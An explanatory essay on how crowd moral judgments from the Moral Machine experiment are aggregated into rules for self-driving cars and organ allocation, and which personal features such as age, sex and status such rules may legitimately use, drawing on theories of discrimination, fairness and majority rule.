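# Which personal features may a crowd's moral verdict use when deciding whom to favour?

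## How crowd judgments about whom to save are collected and combined

An aggregated judgment is a single verdict or scoring rule computed from many people's separate moral judgments. Researchers have built such rules for self-driving cars and for matching donated kidneys with patients. Anyone who builds one has to decide which *personal features* it may use. These are facts about who someone is or what they have done, such as age, sex, wealth, health, social role and past conduct.

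Suppose a self-driving car's brakes fail and it can only stay on course or swerve. If it stays on course, it will kill a female doctor who is crossing against the signal, and if it swerves, it will kill a male doctor who is crossing on green. Letting a crowd decide means asking many people which outcome they prefer and programming the car to do what their combined answers favour.

The programmer needs a rule before any accident happens, and each accident will involve different people on a different road, so a simple poll would be enough only for a single case. Whoever builds the rule has to collect answers to many cases, break the cases down into features (sex, age, the number of people, whether the car must swerve) and estimate how much each feature affected the answers. If the respondents tended to spare women, the finished rule will tend to spare women, whether or not any of them would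 have voted for a law that favours women.

### The Moral Machine experiment

The case of the two doctors is a sample screen from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of about 40 million decisions by over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

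A visitor to the site sees two pictures of the same emergency. The car stays on course in one and swerves in the other, and a different group of characters dies in each. The visitor clicks on the outcome she prefers. A session has thirteen of these dilemmas. The twenty possible characters include boys and girls, old people, a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, athletes, "large" people, executives, doctors, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

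Twelve of the thirteen dilemmas in each session test a planned contrast, two each for species, number, age, sex, physical fitness and social status, and the other is entirely random. Awad and colleagues explain in their supplement that an age dilemma has equally many characters on each side and matches them by sex, so a boy may be set against a man or an old man but not an old woman. In a number dilemma, both sides have the same characters and one side has extra ones. For each contrast, the software also randomly varies three more attributes: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one of the groups is in the car, and whether the pedestrians have a green light, a red light or no signal. This makes nine attributes and about 26 million possible dilemmas.

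The design gains precision by making the scenarios quite unrealistic. The visitor knows for certain who everyone is and who will die. She must also favour one side, and critics and the researchers still disagree about how much that forced choice shaped the answers.

### The average marginal component effect

To get from clicks to weights, Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, a survey technique in which researchers vary several attributes at once, at random, and work out afterwards how much each one affected people's choices. Their measure is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced in 2014. Here it is the average change in the probability that respondents spare a character when one attribute changes and the others vary as they do in the experiment. In notation close to that of *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*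 (2026):

$$\text{AMCE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\bar{Y}(\text{young}, A) - \bar{Y}(\text{old}, A)\right]$$

$\bar{Y}$ is the share of respondents who spare a character with the attributes in brackets, and $A$ is all the attributes other than age. The expectation is taken over the distribution of $A$ in the experiment.

In an example with invented numbers, every dilemma is a choice between saving one child and saving one old person, and the dilemmas differ only in who survives if the car stays on course. If staying on course saves the child, 80 per cent of respondents choose to save the child, and if the car must swerve to save the child, 70 per cent still do.

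| Invented shares of respondents who spare this person | Staying on course saves them | Only a swerve saves them | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Old person | 30% | 20% | 25% |

The AMCE for age is 0.75 minus 0.25, or 0.50. Sparing one side always means killing the other, so the crowd spared the child three times in four. The same four shares also give an AMCE for staying on course. The columns average 55 and 45 per cent, so that effect is 0.10.

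*Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) warns that an AMCE averages over respondents as well as over the other attributes, and so can mask differences between respondents. The result for the invented crowd would be the same whether everyone spares the child three times in four, or three quarters of them always do and the rest never do. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), citing work by Abramson and colleagues, notes that an AMCE also mixes the direction of people's preferences with their intensity and can therefore point the opposite way from the majority. In another invented crowd, forty people in a hundred always spare the child, while the other sixty spare the old person 55 per cent of the time. The child then survives in 67 per cent of all answers and the AMCE for youth is 0.34, although most of the crowd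 leans towards the old person.

### The nine effects

Awad and colleagues showed most of their results in a chart, but Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) give all nine as numbers in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*. The last column marks each one as a personal feature or a *structural feature*, which is a fact about the situation rather than about who the people are.

| Attribute | Side the crowd favoured | AMCE | Kind of feature |
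|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans over pets | 0.58 | Neither |
| Number | More characters over fewer | 0.51 | Structural |
| Age | Young over old | 0.49 | Personal |
| Lawfulness | Crossing legally over illegally | 0.35 | Personal (conduct) |
| Social status | Higher over lower | 0.35 | Personal |
| Fitness | Fit over large | 0.16 | Personal |
| Sex | Women over men | 0.12 | Personal |
| Relation to the car | Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | Structural |
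| Intervention | Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | Structural |

Crossing on red is a personal feature, but unlike age or sex it is also conduct, because the pedestrian could have done otherwise. Species is in the list because the website's scenarios included dogs and cats, and a preference for humans over pets favours no person over another. The entry for passengers and pedestrians is debatable. A person's location is a fact about the situation, but the passenger chose to get into the car, and a reader who thinks this choice matters morally will want to count it as conduct too.

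The sizes of the effects depend heavily on how the website paired the groups. In the data behind these numbers, the young always faced the old and women always faced men. Awad and colleagues expect that if pairs of similar groups, such as men against men, appeared equally often, the effects of species, age, sex, fitness and status would halve. The effects of lawfulness, intervention and relation to the car would grow, and that of number would not change. The effect of age would then fall from 0.49 to about 0.25, well below that of lawfulness. Real accidents do not sort their victims into young and old, so an engineer who used 0.49 as the weight of youth in a car's software would largely be copying the website's choice of pairs.

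The researchers also compared single characters with an ordinary adult man or woman. Respondents were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl than the adult, and 16 points less likely to spare a cat. They spared the criminal less readily than the dog but more readily than the cat, which put the criminal near the bottom of Awad and colleagues' ranking.

Probably few of them would defend this as a rule for traffic. An AMCE measures what influenced people's choices, but not their reasons. Any single answer would look the same in the data whether the visitor had weighed all nine attributes carefully or followed a rule of thumb such as always letting the car go straight on. There is some direct evidence that what people chose differed from what they would stand by. After the session, the site showed visitors how much each attribute had weighed in their decisions and let them adjust the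 weights with sliders. Paulo and colleagues report that more than 99 per cent of the 585,531 visitors who got the chance moved at least one slider, though some of the corrections may have been tiny. The researchers do not defend the preferences either. They call the status contrast "social value" in their supplement, but add in a footnote that they mean the widespread perception of the characters, that they do not endorse valuing some humans above others, and that they are not suggesting that cars should discriminate on any of these grounds.

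### Whose judgments they are

For the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, Awad and colleagues calculated all nine effects separately for each country, then grouped countries with similar results into three clusters. The Western cluster consists of North America and many European countries; the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia; the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some countries under French influence. The preferences for the young and for people of high status are much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern. The preference for high status also rises with a country's economic inequality. Southern respondents strongly favoured women and fit characters, and had a weaker preference than the others for humans over pets. The only preferences that were about equally strong in all three clusters were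 those for people crossing lawfully and for pedestrians over passengers. A worldwide figure for age or sex therefore averages countries that differ a good deal, and a car programmed to follow it would match the preferences of few of them well.

The respondents selected themselves, coming to the site because it went viral. About 586,000 of them gave demographic details, and only 27 per cent of these were women. Most users were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. This probably did little to change the direction of the effects. When the researchers split the respondents by age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, no split reversed any of the nine effects. Men also favoured female characters, for example, though less strongly than women did. The researchers also reweighted their American respondents to match census data on age, sex, income and education,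 and little changed except the small effect for pedestrians.

The sizes of these preferences are less certain. Reweighting works only if, for example, young women who visited the site think like young women who didn't, which Awad and colleagues call a strong assumption. They ran the reweighting check for one country out of 130. The global figures also give more weight to countries with more visitors, though the researchers think that counting every country equally, or in proportion to its population, is just as open to criticism. They advise policymakers not to take the data as the final word on what societies prefer.

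### Learning each voter's model and holding a vote

The other main way of combining judgments starts by modelling each respondent separately. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2018) applies this approach to 18.3 million Moral Machine comparisons from 1.3 million people. It describes each possible outcome as a list of features, such as the number of victims and their sex, age, health and species. An algorithm uses each respondent's comparisons to estimate a weight for each feature, chosen so that the outcomes this person preferred get higher scores. The individual models are then merged into one, a step that Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, describe as simply averaging the weights. When a car meets a dilemma, its software multiplies the features of each available outcome by the average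 weights, adds up the results and picks the outcome with the highest score. The software does not need to count votes, because Noothigattu and colleagues prove that under their statistical model the top-scoring outcome would win, or at least tie, under practically any common voting rule. They reserve the procedure for cases in which every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not settle it.

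Thirteen comparisons are very few from which to learn a person's moral outlook. Models of individuals are too inaccurate, so *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) treats 197 countries as the voters. Averaging the weights also works against minorities. Feffer and colleagues study a population of two groups, each with uniform views, and show that the smaller group wins a smaller share of the disputed cases than its share of the population, even if everyone answers honestly. The minority's share of wins falls further as its disagreement with the majority grows. Using their geometry, which represents each group's weights as an arrow, a minority of 30 per cent wins about 26 per cent of the disputes when the arrows are at a right angle and about 13 per cent when they are 150 degrees apart.

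A learned weight is no better than an AMCE as a measure of what anyone's life is worth. Noothigattu and colleagues make this point against a related kidney exchange scheme, which turned people's choices between types of patient into weights for the patients. They observe that if nine in ten people would give the kidney to the younger of two patients, the younger one is not necessarily worth nine times as much to society.

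## What makes a personal feature morally relevant, and what makes its use wrong

Crowd data can show that a feature influenced people's answers. Whoever turns those answers into a rule still has to ask whether the feature gives a moral reason to save one person rather than another, and whether the decision-maker may act on that reason. A feature is *morally relevant* if it gives a real moral reason to favour one person in the decision at hand, and *illegitimate* for a given decision-maker if they may not use it, either because it is irrelevant or because using it wrongs someone.

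### Influence, relevance and permission

The Moral Machine's respondents spared fit characters more often than large ones. Perhaps some of them found athletes nicer to look at. That preference would show up in the AMCE, but a person's looks are no reason to let her live. A feature can also be morally relevant without appearing in the data. A driver's promise to protect his passenger, for example, may well give him a reason to do so, but the website's scenarios included no promises.

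A feature can also give a reason that some decision-makers may not act on. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, mentions a person who is close to discovering a wonder drug. Many people would see a reason to save her first, because other lives depend on her, though Frances Kamm and other philosophers have debated when such benefits to third parties count. If islanders jointly own a ship for escaping their volcano, a policy of taking medical researchers first would not give every owner an equal claim on it, so islanders who expect equal concern will reject the policy. If they later sent the ship to strangers on a neighbouring island who have no share in it, they could rescue the strangers in order of social importance without violating anyone's rights, although Taurek adds that this would not show equal concern for them either. The researcher's work is worth as much in both cases,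 but the people left behind on the first island had a claim to the ship.

A feature can matter in itself or only as evidence of something else. People who would save the younger of two patients are often thinking of the years she has left, which her age roughly indicates. Suppose the younger patient is thirty and has an illness that will kill her within a year, while the other is sixty and healthy. If age matters only as a sign of remaining years, the sixty-year-old should now be saved. Someone who still prefers the thirty-year-old must think that age matters in itself, perhaps because she has had less life so far. The AMCE for age cannot distinguish these views because the Moral Machine gave its characters no diagnoses.

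Using a feature only as evidence can still be wrong. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* entry, an employer fires a woman because he expects women of her age to be absent after a pregnancy. His main aim is to keep his workforce complete, but he still commits sex discrimination. A second example from the entry is closer to the use of crowd data. A restaurateur has no view about race himself, but his racist customers will stay away if he hires staff of a certain race. Their preferences make race relevant to his profits, but turning an applicant away because of race still seems discriminatory.

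### Four accounts of wrongful discrimination

In the generic sense, which is broader than the legal one, to discriminate against someone is to disadvantage them because of a trait they have. Such discrimination is not always wrong. A nurse who sees a patient with a heart attack before one with a sprained ankle disadvantages the second patient because of his health. Philosophers disagree about what makes the wrongful cases wrong, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests their answers on an employer who fires a woman because he dislikes women.

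Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that the wrong in using a personal feature lies in the harm it does. On his account, harm counts for more when it falls on people who are already badly off and do not deserve to be. It also accumulates, since many small acts across a society can hold a group back even if no single act does much. Critics reply with a harmless version of the firing, in which the woman soon finds a better-paid job, she believes she lost the old one over her performance, and nobody ever learns the true motive. The man who fired her still seems to have done wrong, but harm cannot explain why. Lippert-Rasmussen can say that the case reveals only the man's bad character, but then the woman has no complaint of her own.

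Benjamin Eidelson argues that the wrong lies in how the employer deliberates. Respecting someone as an equal means giving her interests the same weight as other people's unless there is a good reason not to. The employer disrespects the woman, even if she ends up better off, because he discounts her interests on account of her sex, which is not a good reason. This account is open to the objection that it makes the wrongness of an act depend on the agent's thinking. T. M. Scanlon has argued that permissibility generally does not depend on that. A man who pulls a swimmer out of the water only in the hope of a reward has the wrong motive, but his act is still permissible. Scanlon makes an exception for discrimination, but Larry Alexander does not and concludes that the disrespect account fails.

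Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. Treatment demeans people when a society's history and conventions make it mean that they are worth less, and when the person who does it also has power over them. Firing a woman for her sex demeans her whatever the employer was thinking, whereas firing her for the number of syllables in her surname would not. Sophia Moreau offers a counterexample to the power condition, in which a male student keeps a female classmate out of a study group because she is a woman. Neither has power over the other, yet he seems to demean her.

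Moreau thinks that discrimination fails to treat people as equals. It can restrict their "deliberative freedom", the freedom to decide where to live, where to work and whom to associate with, without always having to treat a trait such as race or sex as a burden. It can also keep a group subordinate, or deny someone a basic good she needs to be an equal member of society. Isolated cases are hard to explain as a loss of freedom. If one restaurateur refuses to serve a woman because she is a Scorpio, she may be offended, but she will not have to plan her life around her star sign. A trait becomes a standing burden only when many people hold it against someone. Hellman and other critics therefore suspect that the loss of freedom is a by-product of subordination and not a separate wrong.

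In *Wrongful Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) calls the prospects bleak for any account of what makes discrimination wrong that relies on a single factor. So someone designing a rule for self-driving cars or kidney allocation would be unwise to allow a feature just because it passes one of these tests.

### Claims, lotteries and Taurek's coin

A person can also complain that she had as good a claim as someone else but was not treated equally, and this complaint does not depend on any trait. Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, asked when fairness requires choosing by chance and argued that a utilitarian approach is inadequate. The answer he went on to develop separates *claims*, which are reasons that concern what we owe to a person, from other reasons for giving that person a good.

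A personal feature can give a reason to favour someone without strengthening that person's claim. For example, a hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients who will die without it. One is the nephew of a rich man, who would pay for a new ward out of gratitude if the nephew were saved. The ward is a reason to treat the nephew, and possibly a weighty one, but it has nothing to do with what the hospital owes him. His claim comes from his need, and the other patient needs the drug just as much.

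In Broome's theory, fairness concerns only claims, and it is comparative, so equal claims must be treated equally but not necessarily satisfied. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him as saying that people who all get the same amount of a good "have been treated with perfect fairness", however small the amount. It would therefore be perfectly fair to pour the single dose down the sink, but nobody would recommend this, since one of the patients could live. The hospital has to leave one of two equal claims unmet, and a lottery reduces the unfairness by giving each patient an equal chance in place of an equal share. Saunders, in *The Equality of Lotteries*, similarly calls the equal chance a surrogate for the equal claim. Writing after an outcry over the use of a lottery to allocate school places in the English city of Brighton and Hove, he argues that a lottery is better than an auction because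 it excludes unjust influences. When candidates' claims are equal, it is an advantage that a lottery does not depend on who they are.

Taurek would toss a coin to decide whom to save, even when the groups differ in size. He imagines owning a drug that six strangers need to survive. One needs all of it and the other five need a fifth each. A coin toss would give each of the six an even chance. When people object that five deaths are worse than one, he asks for whom they are worse. Each of the five stands to lose his own life, as the one does, and nobody suffers a loss five times as great. He would still toss the coin if it were fifty against one. Lang and Lawlor (2016), in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism*, point out that he nevertheless argues for something weaker than a duty to give everyone an equal chance.

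By the same reasoning, he holds that someone with no special obligations may save one stranger's arm rather than another stranger's life. Few people will follow him that far. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, takes a more moderate position. He agrees that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but thinks we should save the five without tossing it, because the greater good outweighs the unfairness.

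The number of people on each side is a structural feature, but it also affects the case for using personal ones. Tossing a coin to choose between saving five people and saving one saves three on average, two fewer than always saving the five. When the choice is between one person and another, a coin toss saves exactly one, as does any other method. Because the fair method then loses no additional lives, the argument for deciding by sex or wealth instead has to rest entirely on the feature itself.

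### A tie between a man and a woman

A skidding car will hit either a man or a woman, depending on which way it turns. Both are crossing lawfully, and nothing else about them bears on the choice. The crowd slightly prefers to save the woman. The Moral Machine's AMCE of 0.12 for sex means that about 56 per cent of answers spared the woman. Despite this narrow margin, a rule that always follows the majority would kill a hundred men in a hundred such accidents, whereas a coin toss would kill about fifty men and fifty women.

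There is good reason to distrust the defence that, since someone has to die, a slight preference is a better ground for choosing than none. *Against tiebreaking arguments in priority setting* (Jølstad and Gustavsson, 2023) opposes tie-breaking arguments in health care. If the crowd's preference for women is a good enough reason to decide who dies, it should have counted from the start, alongside other reasons. If it was too weak a reason to count then, a tie does not make it stronger. The preference also adds nothing to what the car's maker owes the woman. The man's claim is as strong as hers, yet he gets no chance, although giving him an even chance would not have led to any more deaths. On Broome's theory this is unfair to him, whether or not it is also wrongful discrimination.

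The man's treatment is certainly discrimination in the generic sense. A trait need not be the only or main reason for a decision to count, and he would have had at least an even chance if he had been a woman. Whether the discrimination is wrongful depends on the account. Eidelson's account gives the man the best case, since his sex is no reason to give his life less weight. If the engineer replies that she weighed the two lives equally and only deferred to the public, the restaurateur could say the same about his customers. Her better defence is that she copied a weight from a dataset and never thought about men at all. Lippert-Rasmussen finds that the usual accounts explain algorithmic discrimination less well than the standard cases. One reason is that there may be no disrespectful thought to point to. But Eidelson also holds that respect requires an effort to find out what people's interests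 are, and an engineer who settles who will die without thinking about them has not made that effort.

The man's complaint is weaker on the other accounts. On Hellman's view, the rule probably does not demean him, because a custom of saving women first hardly marks men as inferior. It might demean women if its public meaning is that they are helpless. A rule that favoured men would be far more suspect. On the harm account, someone dies either way and men are not in general the worst-off group, though the extra deaths among men would accumulate if a whole fleet of cars followed the rule. Deliberative freedom, in Moreau's sense, is barely at stake, because nobody plans his life around such a rare accident. Her point about basic goods is more promising for him, if people need equal protection on the public road to be equal members of society.

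So the rule seems to wrong the man, mainly because it is unfair to him and discounts his life for no good reason. Neither complaint would have much force against a private person. Taurek thinks the owner of a drug may give it to a friend, and that the stranger who dies has no right to it and so no grounds for complaint. He judges the captain of a Coast Guard ship differently, because the ship is not the captain's own and everyone in danger has an equal claim on it. The captain owes a justification to those he leaves behind, and "[p]ersonal preferences won't do." The maker of a rule for every car on the public road is much more like the captain than like the owner of the drug.

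The captain can still justify sailing to the larger group if the islanders would all have agreed to this beforehand. In an example from the lecture notes for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), people move around an island unpredictably, and when the volcano erupts there are eighty at one end and twenty at the other. Each of them had an 80 per cent chance of being in the larger group, so a policy of saving the larger group was in everyone's interest. Taurek notes that this justification fails if most people live permanently in the north and a few in the south, because the southerners then know that the policy will work against them. A man is in the same position as the southerners under a rule for saving women, since he knows in advance that it will never favour him. The rule also moves risk from women to men without raising the total number of survivors.

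### The road and the clinic

The tie-break would be just as unfair if a hospital used it to decide who gets a kidney. But a hospital can properly use some features that would be illegitimate in a decision on the road, because the two decisions differ in several ways.

| | A self-driving car in an emergency | A donated kidney |
|---|---|---|
| Time | An instant to choose, but years to write the rule | Hours to choose, and years to write the rule |
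| Information | What the sensors detect, such as the number, position and size of the people | Medical records, blood group, tissue type, time spent waiting |
| Prior rules | Traffic law, which does not rank people | Allocation criteria and a waiting list |
| Who is answerable | The manufacturer and whoever approved the car | The allocation body and the doctors |
| The person not chosen | The car kills them | They stay ill, and may die of the illness |

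If a human driver swerves towards the man in a panic, we would not accuse her of sexism, because she had no time to think. The engineer who writes the car's rule does have time, so she should be able to defend it as carefully as the people who write the criteria for allocating kidneys defend theirs. The cars will apply her rule to people who never agreed to it and cannot object at the time. A patient waiting for a kidney can at least ask in advance why she is low on the list and have mistakes in her records corrected.

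The lack of information is more serious, especially for features that matter only as evidence. A doctor estimating how long a kidney will work in a patient can start with the patient's age and then order tests, but a car that classifies a pedestrian as old because he stoops has no further evidence to check. Even if remaining years of life were a good reason to favour someone, the car would often apply it wrongly.

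Which features are relevant also depends on the purpose of the decision. A patient's blood group matters in allocating a kidney because it affects whether the transplant will work, and nobody thinks it unjust to pass over a patient with the wrong blood group. A pedestrian's blood group is no reason to hit or spare him, because the car is not treating anybody. But if he stepped out on a red light, that may be relevant to the car's decision because it helped create the danger, though it has no bearing on who should get a kidney.

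Finally, the patients are competing for a good that belongs to none of them yet, whereas a pedestrian asks only that the car not run her over. The arguments for lotteries come from cases about whom to help, and they apply only partly to cars. Tossing a coin treats two people equally if the car will hit one of them whatever it does. But if one of them is safe unless the car swerves, the toss exposes him to a new danger, and he can reasonably object to that.

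Waring's *Medical Benefit and the Human Lottery* proposes a scheme for allocating transplants that uses medical features only up to a threshold. The public decides by democratic deliberation how much a patient must stand to gain from a transplant to qualify. Everyone above that threshold has an equal claim, so a lottery picks the recipient, and the public has no say in the choice between patients who qualify. The lottery will sometimes give an organ to a patient who gains five years from it when another would have gained twenty. That is unfair to the second patient if her larger benefit gives her a stronger claim, but only a worse use of the organ if the benefit is just one more reason to choose her.

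## Whether a majority's preference can make a feature legitimate

Someone who trusts crowds more than Waring does could object that if most people want a car to spare the woman, this is itself a reason to build the car that way. The objection works only if people really want the rule, rather than just leaning that way when a website made them choose, and if their wanting it can justify using the feature against the man.

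### Giving people the option of equal treatment

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the Moral Machine had made the public look more in favour of discrimination than it is, because visitors could not ask for equal treatment. For their first study they recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, roughly matching each population by age, sex and ethnicity. After excluding those who failed an attention check, they had 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons. Participants answered eight general questions about how to program self-driving cars, one for each feature. About half, chosen at random, had to say which of two groups cars should kill to save the other, such as elderly people or children. The others could also answer that cars should treat the lives of both groups equally.

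Adding the option of equal treatment changed the results greatly. Of those who had to pick a sex, 87.7 per cent chose to save women, but of those who could choose equal treatment, 97.9 per cent did. Paulo and colleagues give more figures from the study's supplement. When people had to choose between children and the elderly, 96.1 per cent saved children. When equal treatment was an option, 77.3 per cent chose it and only 22.2 per cent chose children. Even support for saving more lives fell, from 99.6 to 60.0 per cent.

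Awad and colleagues replied that the third answer had an unfair advantage, because it was the only one without the word "kill". A car that treats children and elderly people equally will still kill some of them. They pointed out that it would be just as accurate to describe it as a car that kills both indiscriminately.

Bigman and Gray had foreseen part of this problem. In their second study, of 843 Americans from an online panel, the third answer option was that cars should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose this option for sex, fitness and status. But 53.1 per cent preferred to spare people who obeyed the law, and support for ignoring age fell to 61.1 per cent. Awad and colleagues note that on half the questions the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study. Some of the drop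 may come from the different sample, but the wording probably explains much of it.

In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One used only structural features, such as how many people it would save, while the other also used personal features such as age, sex and status. The first car got 89.9 per cent of the vote. But this was also a forced choice, and participants had to accept or reject the personal features together. Someone who wanted cars to spare children but hated the idea of favouring the rich would probably have chosen the first car.

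Awad and colleagues also let visitors adjust sliders after their thirteen dilemmas, each with a midpoint at which both sides counted equally. Among the 585,531 visitors whose settings they analysed, the most common settings confirmed the preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing lawfully. The most common setting was the midpoint for sex and fitness, which had mattered little in the dilemmas, and also for social status, which had mattered a good deal. Awad and colleagues think the dilemmas may have picked up an implicit bias about status that people would not want a car to act on.

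| Feature | Chose to ignore it in Bigman and Gray's second study | Commonest slider setting in Awad and colleagues' data |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 92.6% | Equal |
| Fitness | 88.8% | Equal |
| Social status | 84.7% | Equal |
| Age | 61.1% | Favours the young |
| Lawfulness | Under 47% | Favours the lawful |
| Number | 17.9% | Favours more lives |

The sliders started from each visitor's own answers. Paulo and colleagues suspect that people were reluctant to contradict those answers, which would make the preference for the young look stronger than it is. The result for status is more convincing because people chose equality even though it went against their own answers.

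It is also unclear what people meant by equality. Paulo and colleagues distinguish ignoring people's features from choosing at random. The difference matters most for number. Someone who thinks every life counts equally may save five people over one for that reason, while someone else may toss a coin. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, removed the ambiguity by offering an explicit random draw. They asked 389 Americans about a car that must kill either one bystander or two. Of these, 67.6 per cent chose to kill the one, but 30.6 per cent wanted the car to draw lots. Another 372 people read about an algorithm that could send a specialist to only one of two patients, a fifty-year-old with a 75 per cent chance of survival or a fifty-nine-year-old with an 85 per cent chance. In this case, 51.1 per cent chose the draw.

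People also chose the draw when real money was at stake. In a German laboratory, fifty students each had to decide whether one stranger or two would lose their earnings, and 46 per cent let the computer choose at random. So soft wording alone does not explain the wish for equal treatment. But the patients in the hospital case were only nine years apart, and the older one had the better chance of survival, so that case is weak evidence of how people would choose between a child and an eighty-year-old.

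The two research teams agree that people mostly do not want cars to use sex, fitness or status, so an engineer who programs a car to favour women cannot claim that the public asked her to. Lawfulness and age do have real support, although the result for age changes with the method. A defence based on what the majority wants is therefore possible only for these two features and for the number of people.

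Two papers from 2026 nevertheless use the forced-choice results to evaluate large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates nine AMCEs for each model and measures alignment as their distance from the crowd's. A model that matched all the crowd's preferences would get a perfect score of zero, and one that ignored only sex and status would be 0.37 away. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses national scores for number, age and status to audit robots run by language models. These scores only rank countries against each other. Japan's 0.00 for saving the larger group means that its preference was the weakest of 117 countries, but Japanese respondents may still have wanted to save more people. In both papers, a system can score worse for ignoring social status,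 even though visitors to the site seem to have wanted status ignored once they could say so.

### Three arguments for following the crowd

A rule for every car on the public road is a public policy, and in a liberal democracy a policy's legitimacy depends on the public having a role in shaping it. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, infer that a policy's agreement with public preferences is a reason in its favour, though other reasons can outweigh it. But they also accept that an unpopular law can be legitimate if elected representatives passed it. Its legitimacy then comes from the legislative process, which a survey can inform but not replace. People who judged thirteen imaginary accidents in a survey may well have answered differently if they had been voting on a traffic law.

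A more practical argument is that self-driving cars can prevent deaths only if people use them, and people may refuse to use a car whose ethics they reject. The best rule that ethicists could devise might therefore save nobody. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan call this refusal the ethical opt-out in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*. The best evidence for it concerns the buyers' own safety. In a survey that Savulescu and colleagues describe, 76 per cent of participants wanted cars to save the most lives. But participants rated their willingness to buy a car that would sacrifice them and their families at 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them.

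Buyers seem unlikely to boycott a car because it ignores the sex of pedestrians. Bigman and Gray's third study suggests they would be more likely to boycott a car that considers it. If they did threaten to boycott cars that ignore sex, their threat would resemble that of the restaurateur's racist customers. A boycott of safer cars would lead to deaths as well as financial losses, so a government might have to give in, but the rule would be no fairer to the man who dies because of it. Bonnefon and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They say only that policymakers need to know what people will accept, and take no side on whether to accommodate the public or to change its mind.

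The third argument is that there is no agreed moral theory to follow instead. Utilitarians would divert a runaway trolley from five people to one, some philosophers think this is wrong, and strict egalitarians would presumably toss a coin. Policymakers who rely on experts could pick the ones who agree with them. Philosophers' intuitions also aren't clearly more reliable than other people's. Paulo and colleagues cite Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who found no level of philosophical expertise that reduced the influence of wording and order on moral judgments. Savulescu and colleagues fear that ignoring the public would replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few".

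This argument is good, but it applies only where the theories disagree. Philosophers disagree about whether to save the greater number, but hardly any think a pedestrian's religion should affect whether a car hits him.

*Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, a Behavioral Scientist article by the Moral Machine's creators, rejects coding the crowd's preferences directly into cars. It argues that policymakers should know the public's views, and suggests using them as a tiebreaker when experts cannot agree. This is easier to defend than using sex to break a tie between two people, which a coin toss could settle. If experts are split between two defensible policies, such as saving the most lives and giving everyone an equal chance, some method has to settle it, and following the public is at least democratic.

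### Majorities, external preferences and malice

The Moral Machine never asked visitors to choose between people of different races or religions. Savulescu and colleagues report that in smaller studies many people favoured compatriots over foreigners, and some discriminated by race, class or disability. If broad support were enough to make sex a legitimate feature, it would be enough for race too. Nobody in this debate accepts that, so broad support cannot be enough. A defender of the crowd can reply that broad support still gives some reason to use a feature that is less objectionable than race. That may be true, but she then needs something other than the survey to tell her which features are objectionable.

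A majority can vote itself an advantage at the expense of a group it can outvote, a danger John Stuart Mill called the tyranny of the majority. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a population that is 70 per cent elderly and votes to save the elderly before the young. Sex is a less obvious case, because most of the Moral Machine's visitors were men, and men as well as women favoured saving women. Still, a man who would prefer an even chance has not agreed to give it up just because other men chose to favour women.

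Ronald Dworkin raised a deeper objection in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He separates personal preferences, about what people get themselves, from external preferences, about what others get. Suppose many healthy, racist citizens want a scarce medicine to go to a white patient, although a black patient needs it more. If the government counts their wishes, the black patient's chances depend partly on how much other people respect him, and he is no longer treated as an equal. Dworkin regards this as a kind of double counting, since the white patient benefits from his admirers' preferences as well as his own, and the same problem arises when external preferences are kind rather than hostile.

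Moral Machine visitors judged as onlookers, so practically all their preferences were external. Excluding external preferences would discard practically the whole dataset, including the preference for saving more lives. Only each endangered person's own wish to live would remain. Counting those wishes would favour five people over one but produce a tie between a man and a woman, so the number of people would still matter and their sex would not.

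H. L. A. Hart replied to Dworkin in 1979 that nothing is counted twice. The onlooker's own preference counts once, and leaving it out would count her for less than everyone else. A defender of the crowd can add that Dworkin's target is a government that adds up preferences in order to satisfy them. Someone who says that the car should save the child may be making a moral judgment for others to consider, rather than asking for a preference to be satisfied. This seems right to me of many visitors, but it means that the crowd can contribute judgments to weigh, not a total that settles the matter.

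A judgment is only as good as the reasons for it, and the number of people who share it is at most evidence that those reasons are sound.

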